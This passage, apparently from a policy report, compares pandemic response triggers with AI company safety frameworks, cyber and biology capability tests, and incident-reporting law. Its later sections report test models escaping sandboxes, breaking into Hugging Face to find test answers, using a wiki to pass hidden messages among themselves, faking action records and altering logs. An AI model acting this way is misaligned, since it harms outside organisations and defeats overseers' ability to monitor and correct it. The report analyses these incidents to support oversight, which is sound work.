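| Human cases | 76, mostly mild | Monitoring of exposed workers, antiviral drugs, protective equipment |
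| Deaths | Three | No change in CDC's rating of the risk to the public, which is low |
| Expert risk score | "Moderate" for all three H5N1 viruses scored in 2024 and 2025 | No fixed consequence |
| Spread between people | None identified in the United States | No move to the pandemic intervals |

On CDC's scale, the outbreak clearly belongs in at least the investigation interval, but it is debatable whether it ever reached the recognition interval. Human cases rose quickly in 2024, which satisfies half of the recognition indicator. The other half requires characteristics that suggest increased potential for spread between people. Viruses from both Oregon patients carry a genetic change, PB2:631L, that scientists associate with adaptation to mammals. Officials could count this change toward the indicator, or they could reasonably insist on evidence of transmission. CDC had not specified which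 genetic changes would meet the indicator.

This ambiguity mattered less than it might have because officials could take low-cost measures without a change of interval. After Oregon's first human case of 2026, local officials offered antiviral drugs to the patient's household, monitored people who may have been exposed and supplied protective equipment to farm workers (Herriman, 2026, *Oregon reports its first human bird flu case of 2026*). These are sensible steps for a virus that people catch from animals, and officials did not close schools because they had no reason to.

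The old severity index would have misled officials again. Three deaths among 76 known cases is a fatality rate of 3.9%, which would be Category 5 if the virus were spreading, but most of the American patients had mild illness, often little more than sore eyes. The new severity framework avoids this error because officials do not use it until they have enough cases and clusters of person-to-person spread.

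The vaccine decisions are harder to defend as an example of planning. HHS awarded Moderna $176 million in July 2024 to develop an mRNA vaccine against pandemic influenza, and another $590 million in January 2025. Avian Flu Diary (2025) reported that in March, CDC's experts scored two more H5N1 viruses as moderate risks, slightly below the Texas virus. In May, HHS canceled the award, saying that mRNA technology was under-tested. The department may have had other reasons to doubt the vaccine, but the virus's assessed risk was still moderate.

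The invented figures used earlier for an early vaccine order assumed that a pandemic would cause $100 billion in losses and that the order would prevent 40% of them. On those figures, spending $766 million is worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic exceeds about 2%. The figures are generous for a contract that mainly covered development, but a rule for standing down would still have required HHS to say which part of the calculation had changed: the probability, the likely harm, or the expected benefit of this vaccine. The 2014 framework only asks officials to "evaluate" whether the scores support vaccine development, so HHS did not have to connect its decision to the scores.

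Ending a response also affects the indicators used to track the threat. CDC ended its emergency response to H5N1 in July 2025, after several months without a human case, and cut back its public updates. According to CDC's *A(H5) Bird Flu*, health workers had found 64 of the first 71 cases by monitoring people exposed to animals, and only seven through routine influenza surveillance. If states monitor fewer farm workers, the case count will fall even if the virus infects just as many of them. A rule that ends measures after a period with few or no cases therefore needs to require a minimum amount of testing, or officials could meet it by testing less.

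## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks: cyberattack and biological weapons

CDC scores animal viruses with its own panel of experts, but the company that builds a frontier AI model usually also writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and chooses the safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for doing this. A federal trigger would probably borrow from these frameworks, so it matters how exact they are and how easily the companies can change them.

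### What the three frameworks say

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025 and has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind published the third edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The table gives the key wording from each framework. "Uplift" is the industry's term for the extra ability a model gives its users, and a "zero-day" is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about.

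| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or automating the search for useful flaws. Critical: new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal", or working zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause extra harm "at severe scale" |
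| Known biological weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that causes extra harm "at severe scale" |
| New biological weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could produce a threat without human help | No separate threshold |
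| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
| Who can change the rule | Board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's leadership, with the same advice | Google |

Each threshold comes with safeguards. When Anthropic decides that a model could help novices make a known weapon, it applies its ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), vetting of users who want exemptions, and stronger security against theft. OpenAI does not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even one it does not plan to release. This partly solves the problem that a trigger tied to release can come too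 late.

Most of these thresholds require a decision rather than trigger an automatic response, because someone has to judge whether a model "significantly" helps a novice. That person nearly always works for the company. In one situation, when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, Anthropic also requires approval from its Board and the Trust, a body with a say in choosing the company's directors.

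The wording of OpenAI's High thresholds leaves a lot open to interpretation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 edition, points out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. It also calls the High threshold for cyberattack vague and questions the word "automating", since a model might greatly strengthen human hackers long before it could replace them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* describes the High level for cyberattack differently, as covering a model that can develop working zero-day attacks. That is narrower in one respect than the framework's definition, which is based on the general idea of "removing bottlenecks" to cyber operations.

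Anthropic's table has no cyberattack threshold. The company says it addresses some important risks outside this policy, and it restricts cyber misuse. But a government could not copy a cyberattack threshold from the table, even though test results are easiest to interpret in this field.

### How the companies have changed their rules

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company in advance to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed deployment only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

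In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise. It argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

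The policy now commits Anthropic to a delay in two main scenarios. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, all its competitors can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. Both commitments cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. Neither would require a delay for a model that crossed the threshold for new biological weapons but not the one for AI research. Anthropic would still have to publish an analysis of the risk, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

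Anthropic's argument has some force, and it also supports government triggers, because a federal rule that applied to every American developer would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping first. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

Several smaller changes also made the policy looser:

- **October 2024.** Anthropic stopped relying on tests that it had specified in advance. It said that its most accurate tests changed too often, and that fixed ones could miss new risks or overstate old ones. It now had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold.
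- **October 2024.** It lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, having finished its latest round three days late. It said that the shorter interval had led staff to test often at the expense of testing well.
- **March 2025.** It dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before building models at the level below, because dangerous abilities did not arrive in neat groups.
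- **May 2025.** It excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model.

The last change came eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing is similar to that in the dispute over definitions before Phase 6.

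Other revisions made the policy stricter. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and since July the company has had to disclose, in general terms, where it removed material from the public versions. It also publishes every revision with a list of changes, so outsiders can at least see which promises it has dropped. Revisions by CDC and WHO are less convenient to trace.

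OpenAI's original framework (2023), which it called a living document, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons and autonomy. Under that framework, OpenAI could not deploy a model still rated above "medium" after safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the next edition as a sharper focus on the most important risks. That edition removed persuasion, leaving it to OpenAI's usage rules and other policies. The subject has since returned in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers.

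The 2025 edition also added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, would announce the adjustment, and would keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's, but in both cases a competitor's behavior can weaken the rule.

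On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before. On August 18, OpenAI said it was revising its safety framework again as its models approached the top level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

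OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This may be the closest any company has come to stopping training because a model reached a capability threshold. But the company was also tightening its security because another unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into outside systems during a test, so it is hard to tell whether the rating alone would have led to a pause.

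"Cannot rule out" is a standard of evidence, and it matters as much as the threshold itself. Anthropic used the same standard for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI used a similar one in July 2025 when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology without definitive evidence. Under this standard, a model meets the threshold when the company fails to show that it is safe, which can happen long before anyone shows that it is dangerous. The cost-loss rule supports this standard for cheap measures such as classifiers, but it would be a poor standard for blocking a release, since companies will find it harder to rule out dangerous abilities with every new model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that ruling out its threshold for automating AI research required more subjective judgment than it would like.

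### Attacking a simulated company

Cyberattack is the clearer of the two indicators because testers can build a copy of the target and let the model attack it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, in which a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in sequence and recover from its mistakes.

Until early 2026, no publicly released model had completed the institute's range "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network in which the testers had planted a route for the model to find. In April, the institute reported the first success, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That version finished 3 of 10 attempts and a later one finished 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also solved "Cooling Tower"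 in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had solved that range, which simulates an industrial control system.

The institute then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team says in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the aim was to test whether a model could find a way in by itself, with no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The work took five months.

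The institute published the results on December 1, 2026:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

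Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate on this network. If the true rate were below 78%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time. Few early results in the influenza cases were this clear.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways in which the test conditions favored the models. OpenAI supplied versions without the cyber safeguards that customers get. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold.

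Other conditions made the attacks harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no users they could trick into opening a malicious email. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better prompting or more computing might bring out more ability. It also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time.

### What the result means for "Critical"

OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it released the model on November 17. The institute had tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13 and later said that its results supported the rating. The results mainly concern the half of OpenAI's definition that requires a model to carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests this fairly directly if a network without active defenders counts as a hardened target.

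The other half concerns zero-day attacks on many critical systems, and the evidence for it is more mixed. SecurityWeek reported that GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days on its own in OpenAI's tests, broke out of a web browser's protective "sandbox" and took full control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside security company Irregular, tested the model on real software and hardware. Its success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI's definition requires only one of its two halves to be met, so the first is enough for the rating.

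OpenAI released both Astra models despite their Critical rating. It released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on cybersecurity help and reserved a more permissive version for vetted security professionals. OpenAI's framework provides for release with such safeguards, so the main issue is how good the safeguards are. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

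A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding within eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can ban an account after the third or fourth. Even so, a threshold for safeguards should measure how long they withstand a persistent attacker, as well as the share of single attempts they block.

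Keeping the tests hard enough is also a problem. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and that spring's models were already ahead of the new trend. At that rate, abilities would slightly more than double in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. The models solved the range the first time the institute used it. A trigger tied to a single test would now be permanently met and could not distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from a much more dangerous successor. Government testers need several unsolved ranges in reserve, much as CDC would need a severity scale that went beyond Category 2.

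### From a simulated network to a defended one

The Zero Energy result shows that a model can find and exploit weaknesses in a well-designed network without human help. It does not show whether the model could avoid detection, keep its access for weeks or do serious damage. A run of 15 hours gives a real company a lot of time to notice unusual activity, possibly within the first hour, and disconnect the affected machines.

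The low cost makes this less reassuring. If security teams stopped 49 of every 50 attempts and each attempt cost $168, an attacker would spend about $8,400 per successful break-in, far less than a large ransom. The attacker would also set off 49 alarms, but these could be spread over 49 companies. To estimate the danger properly, testers would need to know how much the success rate falls when people are defending the network. The institute could measure this by putting a professional security team on the range. It has announced a smaller refinement, a version of Zero Energy that separately tests an attacker starting outside the network and one with an existing foothold.

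Reports of actual attacks are the other way to check. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 observers had not yet seen a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record number of software fixes companies were issuing. Two months later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, together with software that security professionals had written to test their clients' security. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

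This fits poorly with a scale based only on the abilities of the best models. The harm that the NCSC observed came from moderately capable, widely available tools used against organizations that had neglected basic precautions. It did not require anything like the original research that the Astra models did on Zero Energy. In influenza terms, the harm depended more on spread than on severity. A government would therefore need misuse indicators, such as the number of AI-assisted attacks reported each month, as well as capability thresholds.

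The two kinds of indicator may converge if abilities that are now rare become widely available. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models with downloadable weights trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in cyber tests, and later measured a narrower gap. It cautioned that this lag might not hold for the sudden gains of 2026. If it does, OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra give defenders some months to fix their systems before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and no safeguards. The NCSC seems to read the situation this way. It told organizations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as the institute's results, that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all of them.

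This suggests that under a federal trigger, a result like Zero Energy should lead to defensive measures as well as restrictions on the model. A federal agency could have a standing instruction to warn hospitals and power companies within, say, two days of such a result. The institute finished testing four days before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the public read the results two weeks after the release.

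### Testing whether novices can do the biology

Researchers cannot build a harmless simulation of an entire biological attack for a novice to attempt, so they have to test parts of the work with safe materials, or ask the model questions and have experts grade the answers. Models do very well on written tests, but a good answer about a laboratory procedure may not enable someone with no laboratory experience to carry it out.

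In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The main measure, fixed beforehand, was the share of participants who completed the core set of tasks.

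Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without.

A result of four against five gives only a very rough estimate of the size of the effect. By a standard calculation from these counts, the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without it to nearly three times as high. If AI had doubled the chance of success, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of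 0.74 to 2.62. They also found that people with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps.

The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, since nearly everyone in both groups failed. It is weak evidence against a smaller effect, and it can't settle how much the far more capable models of late 2026 would help. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about half a year after the laboratory work ended, whereas the institute published its cyber results within three weeks of testing. Companies can use a trial this slow to correct a threshold for the next generation of models, but not to decide whether to release the current one.

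### Anthropic's two biology ratings

Anthropic's lower threshold concerns weapons that already exist. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached this threshold and applied the corresponding safeguards, according to the system card, the safety document released with the model in September 2026. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

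The higher threshold has unusually detailed terms. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading programs. A model meets the threshold if it would let this team design, test, produce and spread a new agent without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world, as the team would otherwise have to do. This is clearer than "meaningful assistance", but it is very hard to test. Because nobody can recruit a few dozen such teams and see how many succeed, Anthropic has to infer the answer from smaller tests and expert opinion.

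Anthropic has also changed the terms over time. In March 2025 the corresponding threshold covered substantial help to the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Anthropic revised its definition again in May 2026, six months before the Mythos 5.2 rating, to "better track the threat model of concern". The new version covers teams with less money than a state but requires more of the model, so it is unclear whether it is stricter overall.

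The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed that the model fell short of the higher threshold but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt is reasonable, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy and its successor succeeded every time. If every model fails a biology test, the results show little about how close the next model is to passing.

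### How experts can agree on the result and not the threshold

Part of the disagreement is about how hard the testers tried, because a test result depends on the instructions, tools and time the model was given. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and choosing the best one. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues wrote their own questions, some of which may have been poor. That is the right test if the threshold is about what a typical novice can do, but it understates the danger if the threshold is about what a novice could do after six months of practice with the model.

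Specialists also use different baselines. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet of 2025. OpenAI's High threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's higher threshold uses the best AI models of 2023. Suppose that 3% of novices could complete some task with the tools of 2021, 6% with today's internet and 7% with a new model. The model would more than double the 2021 success rate but barely improve on today's internet. Two experts could accept all three figures and still disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

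A fixed past baseline captures increases in risk that build up over many releases. If each new model were compared only with the one before it, small increases could add up to a dangerous level without any model crossing the threshold. A recent baseline is better for deciding whether a particular release makes things worse, which a regulator has to know before blocking it. A federal threshold could include both, with the fixed baseline guiding spending on vaccines and laboratory controls and the recent one guiding decisions about releases.

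The largest gap is between passing the test and causing harm. Someone who can grow cells and produce a harmless virus still has to choose a dangerous one, obtain the materials, avoid being caught and find a way to spread it. Skeptics point to these remaining steps, while others note that small advantages at every step multiply. If AI made each of three steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole chain would become 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Using the ends of the range given by Hong and colleagues, 0.74 and 2.62, that figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 18. The core tasks in the trial showed no such gain, but nine successes in total were too few to detect one reliably.

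These disagreements are also about the probability (p) and the loss (L) in the cost-loss rule. Someone who thinks a biological attack could kill millions will want classifiers on a model that has a 2% chance of helping novices, and might be right even if the trial's main result is correct. Much of the argument over whether a model "has reached the threshold" would be easier to resolve if each threshold stated a probability and a comparison, and led to a measure whose cost was low enough to justify at that probability.

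### A delay that no threshold required

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to give staff time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved.

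This goes further than anything the company's written rules required for biology or cyberattack, but it has almost none of the parts of a pre-committed trigger. Amodei named no indicator or threshold that led to the delay. The six weeks are a minimum, and Anthropic has published no test that the security work must pass before training resumes. The condition for resuming releases is closer to a rule for standing down, but "until the filters improve" lets Anthropic decide how much improvement is enough.

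The benefit of this discretion is that Anthropic could act on a general concern without waiting for a test to confirm it. But other companies and governments cannot plan around a decision they learn about only when it is announced. Nor can anyone infer from it what Anthropic will do next time, when a competitor may be closer behind or investors less patient.

The delay probably has little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The extra security work could still be worthwhile.

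One part of the announcement does resemble a trigger. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. A new model is easy to recognize, the wait follows without a further decision, and it applies while only the company has access to the model. Amodei described the wait as an experiment, so Anthropic can end it without breaking a commitment. A federal version could require every developer to wait 14 days and could give government testers access to the model during that time.

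## What government cannot see: the AI break-ins of summer 2026

A 14-day wait would give government testers time with a finished model, but the break-ins of summer 2026 happened earlier, when developers were still testing their models or using them only for research. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that models under test had entered the real systems of outside organizations. Government usually had no way to find out until the developer or a victim reported the break-in.

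### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with safeguards reduced, in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report starts well before the break-in:

- **May 26.** Agents, meaning copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time.
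- **June 27.** A security alert led staff to the hacking test. The responders on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **July 5.** After a second alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service and shut it down. Testing resumed on July 7.
- **July 11 to 13.** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, announced it without knowing whose agents were responsible.
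- **July 20.** Following a third alert the day before, OpenAI connected its own models to the break-in and informed Hugging Face.
- **July 21.** OpenAI told the public.

The FBI is the first government agency known to have heard about the break-in, and it heard from the victim, Hugging Face. A letter from state attorneys general (2026) says that OpenAI discovered its role only after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that OpenAI realized this on July 16, four days earlier than its report says.

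It is unclear when OpenAI itself informed the federal government. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But Greg Casar, a member of Congress, complained that when he asked which agencies had received information, OpenAI's written reply named none (Casar, 2026).

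### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers, beginning in May. They used it to store information and leave messages for one another. The first person to notice was probably the wiki's administrator, who was deleting their pages by June 19, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

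The public found out about the wiki takeover in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how outside researchers reconstructed roughly 17,000 posts from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, according to Nolan (2026).

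OpenAI said it treated the two cases differently because Hugging Face was a security incident, while the wiki was a case of misalignment, meaning unintended behavior by a model. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The industry does lack such a standard, which is a good argument for creating one. The two cases involved similar behavior, but OpenAI's choice of category determined whether outsiders heard about it within a day or after months.

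### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

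The search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for the independent research group METR, and disclosed it on September 9. A much wider scan of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. In its two public accounts, Anthropic describes notifying the victims but does not mention notifying any government. Casar asked Anthropic whether it had told any government body about such events, and wrote that the company's reply did not address the question.

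Less is on record about the other two companies, Meta and Google. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* dates Meta's disclosure to within days of OpenAI's. Google's came in September, when The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies.

In another case, a government body was the first to know. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions there. The institute reported this on August 4, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

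| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When government was told | When the public was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, German wiki | From May | Apparently the wiki's administrator, later outside researchers | Unclear | September 4–5 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | Before July 20, by Hugging Face | July 16 (the break-in), July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | Anthropic, on July 23–24 | Unclear | July 30 |
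| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic, in August | Unclear | September 9 |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Within days of OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| UK test of Claude Mythos 5 | Unclear | The AI Security Institute | A government body ran the test | August 4 |

### Evidence that only the developer holds

The clearest early indicators were internal test records, which a federal agency would not have seen even with a perfect plan. OpenAI had an observation in May and two alerts before the break-in, and any of the three could have served as a threshold.

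Anthropic's case is in some ways worse for government, because the company had the evidence but had not read it. The April incident went undetected for about three months and the January one for about seven. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so a notification duty would have to come with a minimum standard for reviewing test records, much as bird flu counts need a minimum amount of testing.

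Models that developers use only internally are also hard for government to see. OpenAI says the model that drove most of the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype it never intended to release. One of Anthropic's incidents also involved an internal research model. A trigger tied to release would not have covered either model.

Even full access to test results would leave some doubt, because models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

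Misuse indicators come from customers' accounts, which the developer can monitor and government normally cannot. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its threat intelligence team had found and stopped a spying campaign run largely with its model (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to Cybersecurity Dive, two senators then had to ask the White House's cyber director what Anthropic had told his office and whether he knew of similar incidents.

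AI developers can also miss things that governments detect. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence services and journalists detected them. An agency that relied entirely on company reports would miss those campaigns.

### What the law required

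California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws requiring notification of AI incidents. The last column is partly interpretation, since no court has ruled on any of these cases.

| Jurisdiction | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | Would it have covered the break-ins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | "Critical safety incidents", mostly ones that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, according to state officials |
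| New York (RAISE Act) | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, since it takes effect in January 2027 |
| European Union (AI Act) | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay. A voluntary code allows 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly Hugging Face, probably not the wiki |
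| United States, federal | No AI-specific duty | – | – | No |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local found that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or wiki incidents either. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe, which State Assembly analysts summarize as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

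One clause comes closer because it does not require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Casar's letter notes that OpenAI's agents faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs. But the clause excludes behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and KQED reads this as excluding the Hugging Face test. One could argue the opposite, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, but a reporting duty that depends on such a fine distinction is not much use in an emergency.

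California does require reporting on models before release. Large developers must confidentially send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Internal use is the right subject, but the summary covers only what the company has already assessed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July 5 alert had not yet learned the significance of the agents' behavior in May. A summary sent at the end of June might well have left that behavior out.

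The European duty is broader as written. Its definition includes serious harm to property, which could cover a major break-in, and the voluntary code sets a deadline for cyberattacks by a model. However, the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI could have argued that this exemption covered its research prototype, but one of the other models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in a version with full safeguards.

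Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Congress had passed no law on what counts as an AI incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate. The White House's framework for frontier models had no process for public incident reports. Federal rules on ordinary cyberattacks don't fill the gap, because they mostly require the attacked organization to report, and in Anthropic's cases the victims did not know they had anything to report.

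### Which event starts the clock

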